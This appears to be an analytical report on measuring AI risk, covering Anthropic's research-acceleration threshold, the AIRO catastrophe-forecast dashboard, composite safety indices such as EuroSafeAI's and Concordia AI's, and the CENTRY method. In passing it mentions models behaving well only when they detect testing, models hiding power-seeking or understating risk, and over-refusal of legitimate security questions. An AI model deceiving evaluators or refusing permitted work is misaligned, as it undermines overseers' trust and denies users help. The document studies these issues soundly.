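Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for the speed of its research. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026, in the public version of a report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a true figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

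Anthropic's public statement was defensible because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the statement suggested a comfortable margin that the company's own figures did not support. The estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it could not establish whether the true value was above or below 2. Publishing the interval would have made this clear. Anthropic also chose the index, the baseline and the evidence that outsiders could see.

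Crossing the threshold would not by itself mean that Anthropic's models were dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Faster research could lead to better defences sooner, as well as more dangerous capabilities.

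Chan and colleagues are more concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose people at a company review 800 of the 1,000 changes it makes to its code each week. AI then raises the number of changes to 8,000, and better tools let the staff review 2,400. The company reviews three times as many changes as before, but the number left unreviewed has risen from 200 to 5,600. If the tools instead let staff review 7,900, only 100 would go unreviewed, but a measure of acceleration would be the same in both cases because research would be just as fast.

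A company could therefore publish the share of AI's work that people review and the defect rate in unreviewed work, alongside its estimate of acceleration. It could also compare how much AI helps its safety researchers with how much it helps its capabilities researchers. Pachocki's proposal would link capability to safety by having companies commit not to pass an agreed limit on loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

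In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in response, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A company held back on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. It could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit rose.

### Whether to start with flawed figures

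METR (2026) calls its surveys of AI use a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, and much the same could be said of every measure in this field. The best argument for publishing now is that companies cannot collect the missing data later. METR struggled to find developers willing to work without AI, which shows how quickly it can become impossible to compare work with and without it. Most of GovAI's metrics also lag behind the changes they track, so a series that starts after AI has taken over most research would miss the change.

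As with incident counts, the trend is reliable only to the extent that the flaws stay constant, and they may change as AI does. They would change, for example, if newer models wrote longer programs. A flawed figure can also be worse than no figure if a company uses it to reassure people that it is just below a threshold.

Companies can reduce both problems by publishing their definitions and uncertainty ranges from the start. When they change a method, they can report the old and new figures side by side for several quarters, so that readers don't mistake the change in method for an acceleration in AI.

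## Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Faster AI research may or may not make a disaster more likely, so a measure of acceleration doesn't answer the public's main question, which is how likely a disaster is. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to answer it directly with AIRO, the dashboard of AI forecasts that it launched in September 2026. AIRO's probabilities refer to defined events and dates, but it is hard to find out whether they are right.

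### How AIRO works

Every week, four AI models search the web and submit a probability for each question, along with a short rationale and their main sources. The institute picks the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with only one from each model family. At launch it used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

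AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The main question is about a catastrophe whose proximate cause is AI. The table compares the models' answers from 10 September 2026 with those of the institute's panel of human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

| Period | AIRO: caused by AI | AIRO: any cause | Experts: caused by AI | Experts: any cause |
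|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | – | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.3% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 5% | 10% |

AIRO's figures imply that the yearly risk from AI will rise and then fall. It is 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. The 12-month figure therefore leaves out nearly all of the risk in the models' forecasts.

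For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two average 6%, so neither can be below 4.5%, which puts Opus 5's forecast at least three percentage points below each of the others. The simple average of all four is 5.25%.

### Why the experts' figure is lower

The expert panel's 2% by 2050 is a third of AIRO's figure. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the experts' question counted an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. But expectations about the speed of AI progress could matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The second figure is close to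 AIRO's 6%. The models' and experts' forecasts may therefore differ more on how soon very capable AI will arrive than on how dangerous it would be.

The choice of experts matters at least as much. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 2.1%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

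A looser definition of catastrophe can raise the number much further. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, according to its summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*. AIRO's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

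### Forecasts that depend on capability

AIRO's models also forecast how the risk would change if AI improved faster or slower than they predict. Each model first predicts the highest ECI score that any AI model will have in six months. For 10 March 2027, the median prediction was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a score above or below its own median prediction.

When each model assumed a score at its 75th percentile, which its forecast gave AI a one-in-four chance of beating, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

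The factor describes how much higher the models' estimates of the risk would be after a high score. It does not show that progress itself would cause the extra risk. The estimates might rise because more capable AI is more dangerous, or because a high score would suggest that companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. A government that slowed AI progress without ending the race might reduce the risk by much less than the factor suggests.

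### Whether models match the best human forecasters

The argument for trusting AIRO has three premises: that AI models match top human forecasters on short-term questions, that this skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away, and that the four models' errors are independent enough to partly cancel out.

There is good evidence for the premise about short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single session in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had also warned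 that the comparison was becoming less reliable.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, while always answering 50% would score 50. AIRO's models can search the web, so they should do better than these baselines, but no comparable market price exists for a catastrophe in 2050.

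Live contests don't rely on old human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed his mind over the same period and now thinks AI is close to the top human forecasters, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

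The premise is therefore roughly true of the best AI systems, but AIRO may not use those, because it selects its models for general capability rather than for their forecasting record. The leading entry on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models in a specialised process. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

### Calibration for rare events

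Even an excellent forecasting record is little evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. For rare events, calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) has little effect on scores in the usual benchmarks. ForecastBench, for example, bases its scores on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

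If a model gives a 1% probability to an event whose true probability is 0.1%, this tenfold error worsens its Brier score by only 0.00008 on average. Giving 60% to an event whose true probability is 50% worsens the score by an average of 0.01, over 120 times as much. A model could therefore match the superforecasters' Brier score while being wrong by a factor of ten about everything that AIRO measures in the near term.

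Researchers could test how well a model forecasts rare events by using ordinary ones, such as a particular bank failing next month. If the model gives each of 1,000 such events a 0.1% chance, about one should happen. If ten do, its forecasts are too low. Passing this test would show only that the model can forecast familiar kinds of rare events.

### From next month to 2050

The 2022 tournament is the best available test of whether skill at short-term forecasting helps with forecasting long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so relying on the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about that risk.

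This does not prove that short-term forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions, and 38 questions is a small sample. But the participants also did badly at forecasting AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate how soon it could become dangerous.

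Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would always predict zero AI catastrophes. A forecaster can therefore build a good short-term record by habitually predicting no change, but that habit would be useless for anticipating an unprecedented event.

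*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that forecasters need some idea of the possible disasters to estimate the total risk, but that analysts have not thought of many of them and tend to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophe scenarios. A model that searches the web will mostly find disasters that someone has already described.

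### Four models from two companies

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes answer. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 9% if the correlation is 0.77.

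Some of the correlation among the models' errors is unavoidable, because Spiro measured errors against actual outcomes. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will make the same error on every toss without sharing any bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions with fixed numerical answers. The errors of 15 small models were still correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and pooling the models barely reduced their shared bias.

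Pandemic forecasters had the same difficulty. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining American COVID-19 models improved on a simple baseline by 34%, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would in theory have improved on it by 97%.

AIRO's selection rule probably makes its models' errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. At launch, AIRO's panel consisted of two highly capable models from each of two companies.

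Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, rather than independent judgements. The spread between AIRO's four models is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain its headline figure is.

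### Why outcomes cannot settle the question

If the true risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through the next 20 years without one would be 98%. If the risk were five times as high, the chance would still be 90%. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities within months because they make predictions for many places every day, but there is only one world in which to observe a global catastrophe.

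Waiting until 2050 would not settle the disagreement between AIRO and the expert panel either. AIRO's figure implies a 94% chance of no AI catastrophe by then, and the experts' figure implies 98%, so if none occurs, the likelihood ratio is 1.04 in the experts' favour. Someone who now finds the two figures equally credible would then favour the experts by 51 to 49. A catastrophe would favour AIRO by three to one, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to be useful.

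### What people can check instead

Related forecasts must follow the rules of probability, and anyone can check whether they do without waiting for an outcome. In a simple example from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), the probabilities that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and that they will hold half or fewer must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes harder tests. For instance, if a model assigns 6% to a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% to one with another cause, its probability that at least one occurs and its probability that both occur must add up to 9%.

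AIRO's published figures pass the simplest consistency tests, because they rise with the length of the period and the risk from AI never exceeds the risk from all causes. Its conditional forecasts allow a stricter test. If the risk by 2030 is 0.62% when the ECI score is above the median prediction, it must be 0.32% when the score is below, because the two must average to the overall forecast of 0.47%.

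Coherent forecasts are not necessarily accurate. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent while giving every catastrophe a tiny probability, whatever the actual risk. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconcile another model's related forecasts by examining the reasoning behind them. This reduced violations of coherence rules by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. An off-the-shelf model removed all the violations but made the Brier score 4% worse.

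Intermediate questions have answers within a few years, so readers can check forecasts against events. AIRO's prediction of an ECI score of 176 in March 2027 is one example. The expert panel predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $31 billion in 2026 if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow. The panel also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments, proposes holding forecasters to account for their short-term accuracy while they work on questions relevant to threats to humanity.

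But the link between these questions and a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a smaller disaster could confirm the panel's forecasts about smaller harms and also make a catastrophe less likely.

A sound forecast should also stay about the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. The institute could ask its models separately for the chance that at least 10% of humanity will die and the chance that more than 90% will survive. If the two answers implied risks of 4% and 8%, a weekly move from 6% to 6.5% would mean very little.

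A model can give different answers to an identically worded question. Kauk asked each model the same question five times and found that lasting differences between models and their settings explained only about half of the variation in single answers, while the rest came from differences between runs. Averaging the five answers raised the share from lasting differences to 85%. Kauk used only one English wording, so the effect of rephrasing the question is still unknown.

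### When the forecasters change

AIRO's panel of models changes as better ones appear, so its median forecast can move even if the risk stays the same. The four launch forecasts for 2050 could have been 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%. If a new model forecasting 2% replaced the one at 7.5%, the median would fall from 6% to 3.75%, even if the other three forecasts stayed the same.

Kauk's results suggest that new models may raise the figure more often than they lower it. The typical estimate was 7% for the cheapest models and 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. If more capable models are better judges, their higher estimates are a reason to think the risk was higher all along, not that it rose in the week they joined the panel.

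Human panels have the same problem. In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the current panel gives 5%. The surveys had different respondents and designs, so a chart joining the two figures could misleadingly show the danger more than halving over four years of rapid AI progress.

The institute could separate the two effects by running the old and new panels together whenever a model changes. If the old panel's forecast rose from 6% to 6.2% in a week and the new panel's started at 7.5%, only 0.2 points of the 1.5-point rise could reflect that week's news, and the other 1.3 would come from the change of forecasters. AIRO already publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can at least follow a single model for as long as it stays on the panel.

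The changes also make the conditional forecasts harder to check. A high ECI score in March 2027 would probably come from a new model, which could then join the panel and make its own forecast. That forecast could also change AIRO's figure for 2030, so readers could not test the conditional forecasts just by checking whether the figure rose by roughly the expected factor of 1.42.

### AI systems judging the danger of AI

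The companies that train AIRO's models have a commercial interest in how dangerous AI appears. OpenAI or Anthropic could change the headline figure, even unintentionally, if its training changed how its models discuss AI risk. A model with aims of its own might also have a reason to understate the danger.

There is no obvious sign so far that AI models understate the risk from AI. In forecasts by AIRO's models, AI accounts for about 70% of the total risk of catastrophe by 2050, compared with just under half in the human experts' forecasts. In Kauk's study, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of disaster, which would be unexpected from systems trying to deflect suspicion. But models that only repeated what people had written about AI could give the same answers.

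AIRO's forecasts may also draw on other people's forecasts, or on AIRO's own earlier ones. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, even though the models could not search the web. AIRO's models can, and they may find the expert panel's 2% or AIRO's figure from the week before. Agreement between AIRO and human experts would then be weak evidence that either is right, and an early mistake could carry over from one week's forecast to the next. Since the models list their main sources, the institute could count how often they rely on published forecasts. It could also run a second version of AIRO that blocks those pages.

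## Combining many measurements into one score

AIRO's forecasts rest on judgement, while publishers who test AI models directly get dozens of results in different units, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses and the share of hacking tasks it completes. A composite index combines these results into one score for comparing models. But the score depends on how the publisher combines the results, and two reasonable methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

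### From test results to a score

A publisher builds a composite index by selecting the measurements, rescaling them to a common range, giving each one a weight, and then combining them.

Even rescaling measurements can change the result. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes the most common method, which scores each value by its position between a minimum and a maximum. Suppose attackers get past a model's safeguards in 20% of attempts, and the rates for the best and worst models in the index are 0% and 40%. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), the model scores 50. If a new model with a rate of 80% is added, the first model's score rises to 75, although its safeguards are no stronger. Fixing the ends of the scale at 0% and 100% gives the first model a score of 80 in both cases.

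Another method, standardisation, measures how far each result lies from the average, relative to the typical spread. It stops a measurement from dominating the combined score just because its values vary more. But the average changes when the set of models changes, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

There are three main rules for the last step. The arithmetic mean adds the scores, each multiplied by its weight. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root. For example, with two equally weighted scores, it is the square root of their product. The minimum uses only the lowest score. The table applies each rule to three invented models with safety scores in four areas.

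| Model | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 10 |
| Q | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| R | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the arithmetic mean, P beats Q because its three good scores compensate for the bad one. The geometric mean reduces this compensation enough to put Q ahead, and the minimum removes it. But the minimum also puts P level with R, which is far worse in the other three areas, and it means one unreliable test can determine the whole score.

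The right rule depends on how the harm would happen. If the four areas are different ways of getting help with the same attack, an attacker will use the weakest, so the minimum score best describes the danger. If they are separate harms of similar size, the damage adds up and an arithmetic mean is reasonable. If they are layers of defence that an attacker must defeat one after another, the strongest layer matters most, and even the arithmetic mean is too pessimistic.

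### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines countries' life expectancy, education and income. Until 2009 it was an arithmetic mean. In 2010 the programme switched to a geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully make up for a failing in one area with success in another. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives both formulas, in which L, S and Y are the rescaled scores for life expectancy, schooling and income:

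Old HDI = (L + S + Y) / 3

New HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

The new rule lowered some countries' scores even though nothing in those countries had changed. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) applied the old and new rules to the same data and found that the new one, the geometric mean, considerably lowered the scores of countries with low HDIs, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa. In a reply reprinted by Pelican Web, the UN side argued that people should judge a method by its principles, not by which countries it favours.

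In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion also attacked the principles, pointing out that the new rule greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones. Take a poor country that scores 0.50 for life expectancy and 0.20 for income. If its life expectancy score falls to 0.45, the old rule required the income score to rise by 0.05 to keep the HDI the same. Under the new rule a rise of 0.022 is enough, because 0.45 × 0.222 is about the same as 0.50 × 0.20. In a rich country with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, the same fall in the life expectancy score still requires a rise of 0.05.

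The programme had adopted the geometric mean to limit how far a high score on one measure could make up for a low score on another, yet it reduced the gain needed for this particular trade. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and a small gain is a large proportion of a low score. An AI index that used the geometric mean could have the same problem. A developer that scored 10 for cybersecurity and 80 for biological safety could let its biological safety score fall to 67 without lowering its overall score, if it raised its cybersecurity score to 12.

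In the journal version, Ravallion (2012) proposed a different index to avoid these trade-offs. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that indices of that type have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. A publisher who checks only an index's trade-offs, or only its rankings, can therefore miss a fault in the other.

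VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that any index that includes both income and life expectancy puts a price on a year of life. The UN's reports had never explicitly discussed the price in their index. An AI safety index makes similar trade-offs between its components. If it takes the arithmetic mean of biological and cyber safety scores with equal weights, a ten-point gain on one offsets a ten-point loss on the other, which few publishers would defend if asked directly.

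### Stated weights and actual influence

Paruolo and colleagues found that a component with a weight of 25% in an index usually does not determine a quarter of the result. They measured a component's influence by how much the variation in the index would shrink, on average, if everyone had the same value for that component.

In their main example, a university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the ratings, and teaching and administration for less than 2% each. The dean can correct this by standardising the scores. But if good teachers also tend to do more administration (a correlation of 0.7), teaching then has nearly three times as much influence as publications.

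Real indices had the same problem. The four components of the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33% but roughly equal influence on the score, because countries that did well on one tended to do well on all of them. The paper says the weights in such cases are "little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 ranking of universities by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.

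The largest gap was in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave two of its five parts the same weight. Holding one of them constant would have cut the variation between countries by about two thirds, and holding the other constant, by less than a tenth. Countries that did well on some parts tended to do badly on others, so the parts partly cancelled each other out.

Publishers can't always give each component its intended influence by changing the weights. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would do this for five indices. In four of them, some weights would have had to be negative, which would have penalised countries or universities for good results.

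### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

The group EuroSafeAI hosts an AI index, published in September 2026, that outsiders can check for these effects. A high score on its Systemic Risk Index means a safer model, despite the name. Emmerson and colleagues built it around four dangers from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

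The index uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. Models may have seen these items in training, so their answers to the originals do not count. The team varies each item in four ways: new wording, a more or less formal tone, a different framing, and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider. It also places the item in a simulated job, with background documents and pressure to complete the task. AI models grade the answers that a fixed rule can't grade, and they agreed with human graders almost as closely as the humans agreed with each other.

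Users can choose between an average view, which counts all these answers, and a worst-case view, which averages only the lowest-scoring answer to each item. The worst-case view lowered the scores of all 18 models by 14 to 37 points.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
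| Mistral Small 4 (Mistral) | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama and Gemma look equally safe on average, but Llama is 14 points behind in the worst case. The worst case is closer to what a persistent attacker would find, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a harmful question.

The size of the drop also depends on how many versions of each question the team tries. If a model has a 95% chance of answering any version safely, and the versions are independent, its average score is 95, but its worst-case score is 77 with five versions and 60 with ten. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions per question. Faulty rewrites can also lower these scores, because a single one can determine a question's lowest score. In a blind audit, 83% of the sampled rewrites still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

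### What the overall score conceals

The index also groups models by company, and in the worst-case view of its CBRN scores, a high score clearly compensates for a low one. Google's models score 97.2 on a benchmark of direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, but 24.6 on another whose requests are specific enough for the answers to be of practical use. The index averages the two scores to 60.9, a B-. The geometric mean would be 49 and the minimum 25. Would-be attackers need specific help, so the lower score seems more relevant.

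Each of the four dangers counts for a quarter of the total. Manipulation has eleven graded benchmarks and loss of control has only one, so that one counts eleven times as much as any single manipulation benchmark. It uses multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power, and a model that did might not admit it. Some of the manipulation benchmarks are also only loosely related to manipulation. In one, a model is asked to name a nationality's role models and scores lower if the list leans towards figures from autocratic regimes, which seems closer to political bias than to manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that experts may disagree about which danger each benchmark belongs under.

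The equal weights matter little, for the same reason Paruolo and colleagues found in the HDI. Ranking the nine companies by CBRN score alone gives the same order as the full index. This may be because companies that are careful about weapons are careful about everything else, or because many of the tests measure the same tendency to refuse requests.

Another benchmark, which the dashboard displays but leaves out of the score, supports the second explanation. It consists of legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer. Mistral's models, which come last in the index, score 98.8 on it, and Anthropic's, which come first, score 54.6. The companies' order on this test is almost the reverse of the main ranking. The team had good reason to leave the test out, since refusing legitimate questions is not the danger it set out to measure. But without the test, a model that refused to write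 any code would look perfectly safe on cyberattacks.

### Adding capability to safety

A model that readily agrees to help with an attack is less dangerous if it is too weak to be useful. The EuroSafeAI dashboard therefore lets users include capability with a slider:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and *w* is the weight the user chooses. At *w* = 0 the combined score measures safety alone, and at *w* = 1 it measures only lack of capability.

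Suppose Model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 65, while Model B has 50 and 30. At *w* = 0, A ranks first, 80 to 50. At *w* = 0.5, B ranks first, because A scores √(80 × 35), or about 53, and B scores √(50 × 70), or about 59. The order reverses at a *w* of about 0.40, and no experiment can show whether *w* should be above or below that value. The slider at least makes the choice visible, and 15 of the 21 people in a small user survey said the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings. But the slider also lets a company advertise whichever setting puts its model first.

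The formula's deeper problem is that a geometric mean of safety and incapability is low if either one is low, whereas misuse generally requires a model that is both able and willing to help. The table compares the formula with a simple alternative, which multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety and divides by 100.

| Invented model | Safety | Capability | EuroSafeAI score at *w* = 0.5 (high is good) | Capability × lack of safety (high is bad) |
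|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and careless | 5 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Strong and careful | 95 | 95 | 22 | 5 |
| Strong and careless | 20 | 80 | 20 | 64 |

The EuroSafeAI formula gives all three models about the same score, although only the last would be much use to an attacker. There are good reasons to doubt a high safety score for a strong model. Thieves might steal the model and strip out its safeguards, or it might behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. One could defend the formula by arguing that capability is therefore dangerous in itself, but these concerns don't justify a poor score for a weak model.

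### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has tracked models since 2025 on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It scores each model's capability and safety in four areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control) and combines the two scores in each area into a Risk Index, where a higher number means more risk. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers. Over the previous year the highest Risk Index of any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

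Much of the rise probably came from greater capability, so it does not show that safeguards got worse. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models and about as safe, and they made up most of the models for which no other was both more capable and less safe. The trend also differed between developers. The GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout, while DeepSeek's rose and then fell in three of the four areas.

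Later results have been harder to express in one trend. In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control stagnated, according to a headline about that quarter's report in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. Earlier increases had been 17% to 50% in a year. The larger rise could reflect a real leap in danger, but it could also come from a change of scale in the new version, or from a rule that adds points at a threshold and so turns a small gain in capability into a large jump in the index. Running the old and new versions side by side would separate these explanations, as it would for a change in AIRO's panel.

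Concordia AI also works for one of the companies it tracks, DeepSeek, which commissioned Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These protections are sensible, but they do not remove an evaluator's interest in being hired again.

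### Whether a rising maximum measures risk to society

The percentages in Concordia's first report describe a running maximum, the highest score any model has reached so far, which can never fall. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly charts the "best-so-far" model in each area of capability. This suits capability, because a new model does not make older ones less capable.

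For deliberate misuse, a running maximum of risk is also reasonable. Attackers can choose the most helpful model, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But if a company withdraws a dangerous model that only it could run, the running maximum still includes that model. The highest score among models that people can still use would be a better measure.

For accidents, it matters more which models people use. Suppose a popular model with a Risk Index of 20 handles 99% of all use and an obscure one with an index of 80 handles the rest. The average weighted by use is 20.6. If the popular model's index improves to 15 and the obscure one's worsens to 90, the maximum rises by 10 points but the weighted average falls to about 15.8. The public would probably have fewer accidents, even though the maximum, which is the headline figure, had reached a record high.

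The maximum also tends to rise as a publisher tests more models. If models' scores are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of 15 will be about 67 on average, and the highest of 60 about 73. No score for models includes society's defences, either. If software companies fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers find them, the damage from cyberattacks could fall while the maximum keeps rising.

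### Estimating a hidden risk

Analysts can use measurements as evidence to estimate a risk they cannot observe directly, rather than combining them into a score. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose doing this for AI systems already in use. They define risk as expected harm and would infer it from a system's behaviour.

CENTRY predicts a system's next interaction with its surroundings and measures how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction. It then estimates which hidden causes could explain the difference and updates its own model. It keeps separate estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and AI model, and compares each estimate with its own budget of acceptable risk. Operators can then restrict or replace the component that seems to be at fault.

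Suppose a system has a 5% chance of a fault in its data, a 5% chance of a fault in its AI model and a 90% chance of neither. A system with either fault gives a strange answer 40% of the time, and a system with neither gives one 5% of the time. After one strange answer, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 47%, but the two kinds of fault are still equally likely. Banerjee and Raju concede that behaviour alone may not identify the source of a risk, and they call the division into three components a first approximation.

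This method has an advantage over a composite index because each measurement's influence depends on how strongly it is linked to the hidden risk, not on a weight that someone picked. If two measurements always move together, a well-built model will also avoid counting the same evidence twice. However, someone has to establish those links. Doctors can learn the symptoms of a disease from past patients, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and learned its warning signs. Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY would keep risk within its budget under certain assumptions, but its ratings mean little until someone specifies how bad each outcome is and how much risk is acceptable.

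CENTRY also estimates the risk from one system at a time, using records that usually belong to the company running it, so for now it is more plausible as a tool for operators than as a public indicator.

### One number or several

A single score is easier to report and remember than a table. It can also be more accurate than any one measurement if it combines independent measurements of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel out. A fixed formula also stops companies from advertising only the test they did best on.

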